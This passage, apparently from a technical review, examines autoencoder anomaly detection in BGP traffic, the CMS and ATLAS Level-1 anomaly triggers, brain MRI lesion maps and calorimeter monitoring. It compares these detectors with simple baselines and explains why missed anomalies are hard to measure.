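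According to Adebayo, a power cut and an overloaded router both end the connections that carry BGP updates. The collector then receives almost nothing from the affected networks, and most measurements fall to about zero. An unchanging sequence is easy to reconstruct, so the outage looked like exceptionally calm traffic. If this explanation is correct, the problem is the same one that occurs with blank images.

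The study shows the failure more clearly than its cause. It gives the errors only as plots and does not report how many updates arrived before and during each event. A collector also receives updates from networks that a blackout in Moscow would not shut down. When a connection fails, neighbouring routers normally withdraw the routes that used it, which should produce a burst of updates before any silence. A mistake in scaling the data could also have pushed the errors towards zero. The dataset also covered the Nimda and Code Red worms, but the paper gives no results for them.

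Adebayo proposes adding a monitor that raises an alarm when the number of updates drops well below its recent average, but does not test it. Flagging unusually low reconstruction errors might also have caught both events, depending on how often normal traffic has errors that low.

### AXOL1TL

The CMS experiment at the Large Hadron Collider runs two anomaly detectors, AXOL1TL and CICADA, on live collisions. Protons can collide 40 million times a second, and the first stage of selection, the Level-1 trigger, keeps about 100,000 of these events. It has about 4 microseconds to decide, and nobody can recover an event it rejects. Most of its algorithms look for something specific, such as an energetic muon. AXOL1TL and CICADA are meant to keep unusual events that no other algorithm was designed to find. CMS trained both on "zero-bias" data, which it records without selecting events by their content.

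AXOL1TL has about 50 nanoseconds per event. Its inputs are the momentum and direction of up to 10 jets, 4 electrons or photons and 4 muons, together with the missing transverse momentum, an imbalance that invisible particles can cause. The version that CMS deployed in 2024 was a variational autoencoder with an eight-number code. As Quinnan (2025) explains in *Anomaly Detection in the CMS L1 Trigger with AXOL1TL*, CMS ran only the encoder, which halved the size of the network and the time it needed. Without a decoder there is no copy to compare with the input, so the score came from the code:

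$$\sum_{i=1}^{8}\mu_i^2.$$

Here $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_8$ are the means that the encoder outputs. CMS Collaboration (2026), in *Unsupervised anomaly detection for real-time data acquisition in the CMS experiment*, identifies this as one term of the VAE's penalty, which for variances $\sigma_i^2$ is

$$D_{KL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i\left(\mu_i^2 + \sigma_i^2 - 1 - \log\sigma_i^2\right).$$

An event whose means are all 0.5 scores 2, and one whose means are all 2 scores 32. The first deployed version therefore dropped reconstruction error. CMS made this change to save time, but Choi and colleagues had found that the code penalty was more useful than the full likelihood for detecting digits with a model trained on images of clothes.

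CMS returned to reconstruction error in 2025. Version 5 uses the squared error $\sum_i(x_i - x_i')^2$ between the autoencoder's input and its reconstruction, according to Giacalone (2026), *Machine learning for trigger, reconstruction and generation*. An extra network first turns the event into a short list of learned features. The Fast Machine Learning Foundation's *Anomaly Detection for New Physics at CMS Level 1 Trigger* describes the autoencoder as compressing and reconstructing these features, so the error presumably measures differences between features rather than raw momenta.

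At the same total alarm rate, version 5 detected more of most simulated signals than version 4. CMS changed both the inputs and the score, so the comparison doesn't show which change helped. A conference abstract, *Unsupervised Non-Parameterized Searches for Anomalous Events at CMS Using Wasserstein Normalizing Autoencoders*, proposes the Wasserstein version of the normalized autoencoder as a successor and reports better detection in preliminary studies.

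### CICADA

CICADA uses earlier and coarser data about the event, an 18 by 14 grid of energy measurements from the calorimeters, the parts of the detector that measure particles' energy. The team first trained a convolutional autoencoder with about 300,000 parameters, which was too large and slow for the trigger. They then trained a network with about 4,000 parameters to predict the autoencoder's score directly from the grid. Kennedy (2025), in *CICADA*, gives this score as 32 times the logarithm of the mean squared error. The smaller network runs in the trigger without reconstructing the grid.

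In tests on simulated signals, the small network detected anomalies better than the autoencoder it imitates. Kennedy attributes this to the autoencoder being "too good" at reconstructing events. Training a small network to imitate a large autoencoder may therefore help with the capacity dilemma. The small network can learn only the broad pattern of the autoencoder's scores, so it may not reproduce the low scores the autoencoder gives to anomalies it reconstructs well. Kennedy does not test this explanation in the slides, and the broad pattern could also be little more than the amount of energy in the event.

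### What the triggers selected

During 2024 the two triggers selected more than four billion events. The CMS Collaboration reports that almost 740 million of them, less than a fifth, would not have passed any other Level-1 algorithm. CMS set the thresholds according to how many alarms it could handle. AXOL1TL had five thresholds, which gave from 10 to 1,000 alarms a second, and the loosest corresponds to about one alarm per 40,000 possible collisions. Thresholds can be set this way without estimating how many anomalies exist or how many the trigger catches.

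A single collision rarely identifies the process that produced it, so physicists check these alarms by looking for patterns in large samples. *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment* (Vami, 2026) describes one such check on AXOL1TL. Physicists computed the combined mass of pairs of muons in the selected events and found peaks for two known particles, the J/ψ and the Z boson. The peak for the Z boson, the heavier and rarer of the two, stood out more than it does in zero-bias data. Kennedy reports a similar check in which real events with high CICADA scores contained top quarks.

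These checks show that the triggers select some rare but already known processes. CMS said in August 2026 that it would need further analysis before drawing conclusions about new physics. The Fast Machine Learning Foundation lists data from 2024 to 2026, with the analysis still under way.

Both triggers favour events with many particles and high energy, although CMS acknowledges that other Level-1 algorithms usually collect these events anyway. Their scores can also rise with pile-up, the extra proton collisions that happen at the same moment, because these collisions add particles and energy. An ordinary event can therefore score higher just because the accelerator is running at higher intensity. Quinnan reports a strong correlation between pile-up and AXOL1TL's score. CICADA's alarm rate varied by up to about 20% with pile-up and with corrections to the calorimeter readings. CMS therefore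 has to monitor both triggers and retrain them from time to time.

Complexity bias partly helps in searches for new particles, since many theories predict that these particles are heavy and decay into many others. It would hinder the search if new physics produced sparse events with little energy.

Clarke Hall and Konstantinidis (2025), in *DECADE*, propose a correction for that case. They compare each event only with ordinary events whose most energetic jet and photon have similar momenta. If $y$ is the anomaly score and $x$ holds the two momenta, they replace the single threshold with a function $Y(x)$ chosen so that

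$$P\big(y > Y(x) \mid x\big) = q$$

for ordinary events, where $q$ is the same at every momentum. An event with little energy can then raise an alarm without scoring higher than the busiest events.

They tested this correction only in simulation, with a simplified trigger and their own autoencoder. Of the events it selected, the share that no other trigger had kept rose from 83% to 95%. The largest gain was for pairs of photons without jets, the sparsest events in the test. Detection fell slightly for energetic events with several jets. The correction would take an estimated 8 nanoseconds, and the chip could compute it alongside the original score.

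### A trigger trained with a discriminator

ATLAS, the other large general-purpose experiment at the collider, has deployed an anomaly trigger called GELATO. Its first stage combines a VAE with a GAN, whose discriminator makes the reconstructions sharper during training. Giacalone notes that only the encoder runs in the live trigger because the chips have limited room. The second stage runs a plain autoencoder on the events that pass the first. GELATO therefore does not use the discriminator's score to select events.

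GELATO is also running far below its planned rates. Its first stage keeps about one event a second, against a target of 500, and its second stage keeps about one every ten seconds, against a target of 10 a second.

### Momentum sums and particle counts

These triggers are more likely to select busy events, so an obvious alternative is to measure how busy an event is. Physicists already do this with $H_T$, the sum of the transverse momenta of the jets or particles in an event.

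Rozanov, Laatu and colleagues (2026), in *Real-time event-level zero-shot learning at 150 ns*, compared several scores on simulated collisions, with every threshold set to accept 1% of ordinary collisions. Across 52 samples of hypothetical new physics, $H_T$ kept a median of 75% of the events, an autoencoder 51% and a plain particle count 30%. They used their own autoencoder, which does not reproduce either CMS trigger. Its input was only the 32 particles with the highest transverse momentum, while $H_T$ included every particle above a minimum momentum.

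*Exploring Optimal Transport for Event-Level Anomaly Detection at the Large Hadron Collider* (2024) compares simple rules with an autoencoder from an earlier study on the same simulated dataset. The table gives the AUROC for each of four hypothetical particles:

| Particle | Total momentum | Particle count | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ | 0.741 | 0.891 | 0.885 |
| $h^0$ | 0.708 | 0.738 | 0.755 |
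| $h^\pm$ | 0.926 | 0.878 | 0.900 |
| Leptoquark | 0.842 | 0.875 | 0.856 |

The better of the two simple rules beat the autoencoder for three of the four particles, although the difference for $A$ is within the measurement error. Someone searching for an unknown particle could not know in advance which rule to use. The autoencoder averaged 0.849 over the four particles and the particle count averaged 0.846, so the autoencoder did almost no better than the count. A second autoencoder, trained with an additional objective that contrasts events with altered copies, beat both simple rules on all four particles (0.776 to 0.930).

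In CMS's comparison on simulated data, version 5 of AXOL1TL caught more of the signals than an $H_T$ trigger while raising fewer alarms. The results for plain autoencoders therefore do not carry over to the deployed trigger, which works on learned features. But this comparison also depends on which signals CMS chose to simulate.

### A search in recorded collisions

CMS has also used reconstruction error on stored data, where it had no time limit. Vami describes a search of collisions from 2016 to 2018 for a heavy unknown particle that decays into two lighter ones, each of which produces an unusual jet. One of the search's five methods was a VAE that reconstructed the 100 particles with the highest transverse momentum in each jet.

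Very heavy events are rare in the training data, so the VAE would have flagged many of them just for being heavy. CMS therefore varied the threshold with the combined mass of the two jets, much as DECADE varies it with momentum. Each method kept the 1% of events with the highest scores. If many of these came from one new particle, their masses would cluster around a single value, so the physicists could check the flagged events as a group by looking for a peak.

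CMS found no significant peak with any method. The largest excess for the VAE was 2.3 standard deviations, at a mass of 4.9 trillion electronvolts (TeV), and chance can easily produce an excess of that size somewhere in a wide range of masses. CMS also added simulated signals to simulated background and repeated the analysis to find out what the search could have detected. For both signals in this test, all five methods were more sensitive than a search that ignored the jets' structure, but less sensitive than one designed for the particular signal. Selecting events with a conventional test for the wrong kind of jet made the search less sensitive than not selecting at all.

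### Brain scans

Medical researchers often compute reconstruction error for each pixel, so that a map of the errors shows where a lesion is. Meissen and colleagues found that a much simpler method, marking every pixel brighter than a threshold, worked about as well as autoencoder error maps or better on brain scans.

The appearance of the scans makes this plausible. On FLAIR images, a common type of MRI, tumours and multiple sclerosis lesions usually look brighter than healthy tissue. Suppose healthy tissue has a brightness of 0.5, a lesion 0.9 and a thin fold filled with fluid 0.1. An autoencoder with a narrow bottleneck may return a blurred healthy brain with a brightness of 0.5 in all three places:

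| Pixel | Brightness | Copy | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy tissue | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Lesion | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Healthy fluid-filled fold | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

No error threshold can separate the lesion from the healthy fold, but a brightness threshold of 0.7 can. The complexity of normal anatomy causes the problem here, because every brain folds differently and a short code can't record all the folds, so the resulting errors hide the lesion. Widening the code brings back the capacity dilemma, since a code that can record more of the folds may also reproduce the lesion.

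The brightness rule benefits from prior knowledge that the lesions are bright. It would miss a dark lesion, which an autoencoder could in principle detect. Still, a good result for an autoencoder on bright lesions is weak evidence that it has learned healthy anatomy. For example, the results of Cai and colleagues on brain MRI slices are hard to interpret without knowing how well the brightness rule would do on the same slices.

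GAN detectors that compare a scan with a generated copy can also raise the anomaly score when they copy a healthy structure badly. f-AnoGAN replaces the slow search used by its predecessor, AnoGAN, with a trained encoder, but it keeps the same kind of score and so has the same problem.

### Missed anomalies

CMS also uses an autoencoder to look for faults in its electromagnetic calorimeter, which measures electrons and photons. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection System for Data Quality Monitoring in the CMS ECAL* describes the system, which accounts for how anomalies develop over time and how the response differs between parts of the calorimeter. CMS deployed it during the run from 2022 to 2026, alongside fixed rules that already covered the known faults. *Anomaly Detection Based on Machine Learning for the CMS Electromagnetic Calorimeter Online* (2025) reports a very low false discovery rate,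 which is the share of alarms that are false.

A false discovery rate describes only the inputs that raised an alarm. If a monitor raises 50 alarms and engineers confirm 49 faults, its false discovery rate is 2%, whether the equipment had 50 faults or 5,000. To measure the detection rate, someone has to find the missed faults by another method.

The BGP study could count missed events because the blackout and the worms were famous and had known dates. A disruption nobody noticed at the time would not be in its dataset. In tests on medical scans, experts have usually marked the lesions beforehand, so the detection rate covers only the kinds of lesion they looked for and recognised.

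One can estimate how many anomalies a detector misses by inspecting a random sample of the inputs it accepted. If the share of anomalies among the accepted inputs is $p$, the chance of finding none in a sample of $n$ is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives $p \approx 3/n$, so finding no anomalies in 3,000 inspections gives 95% confidence that the share is below about 0.1%. Among a million accepted inputs, that still allows for up to 1,000 missed anomalies.

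For the triggers, the zero-bias data provide such a random sample, but new physics may be far too rare to appear in it. A process that occurs once in 10 billion collisions would appear on average 0.1 times in a sample of a billion. Even if it did appear, nobody would know how to label it. CMS can simulate particles that theorists have proposed and measure how many the triggers catch, but the detection rate for an unforeseen process remains unknown.
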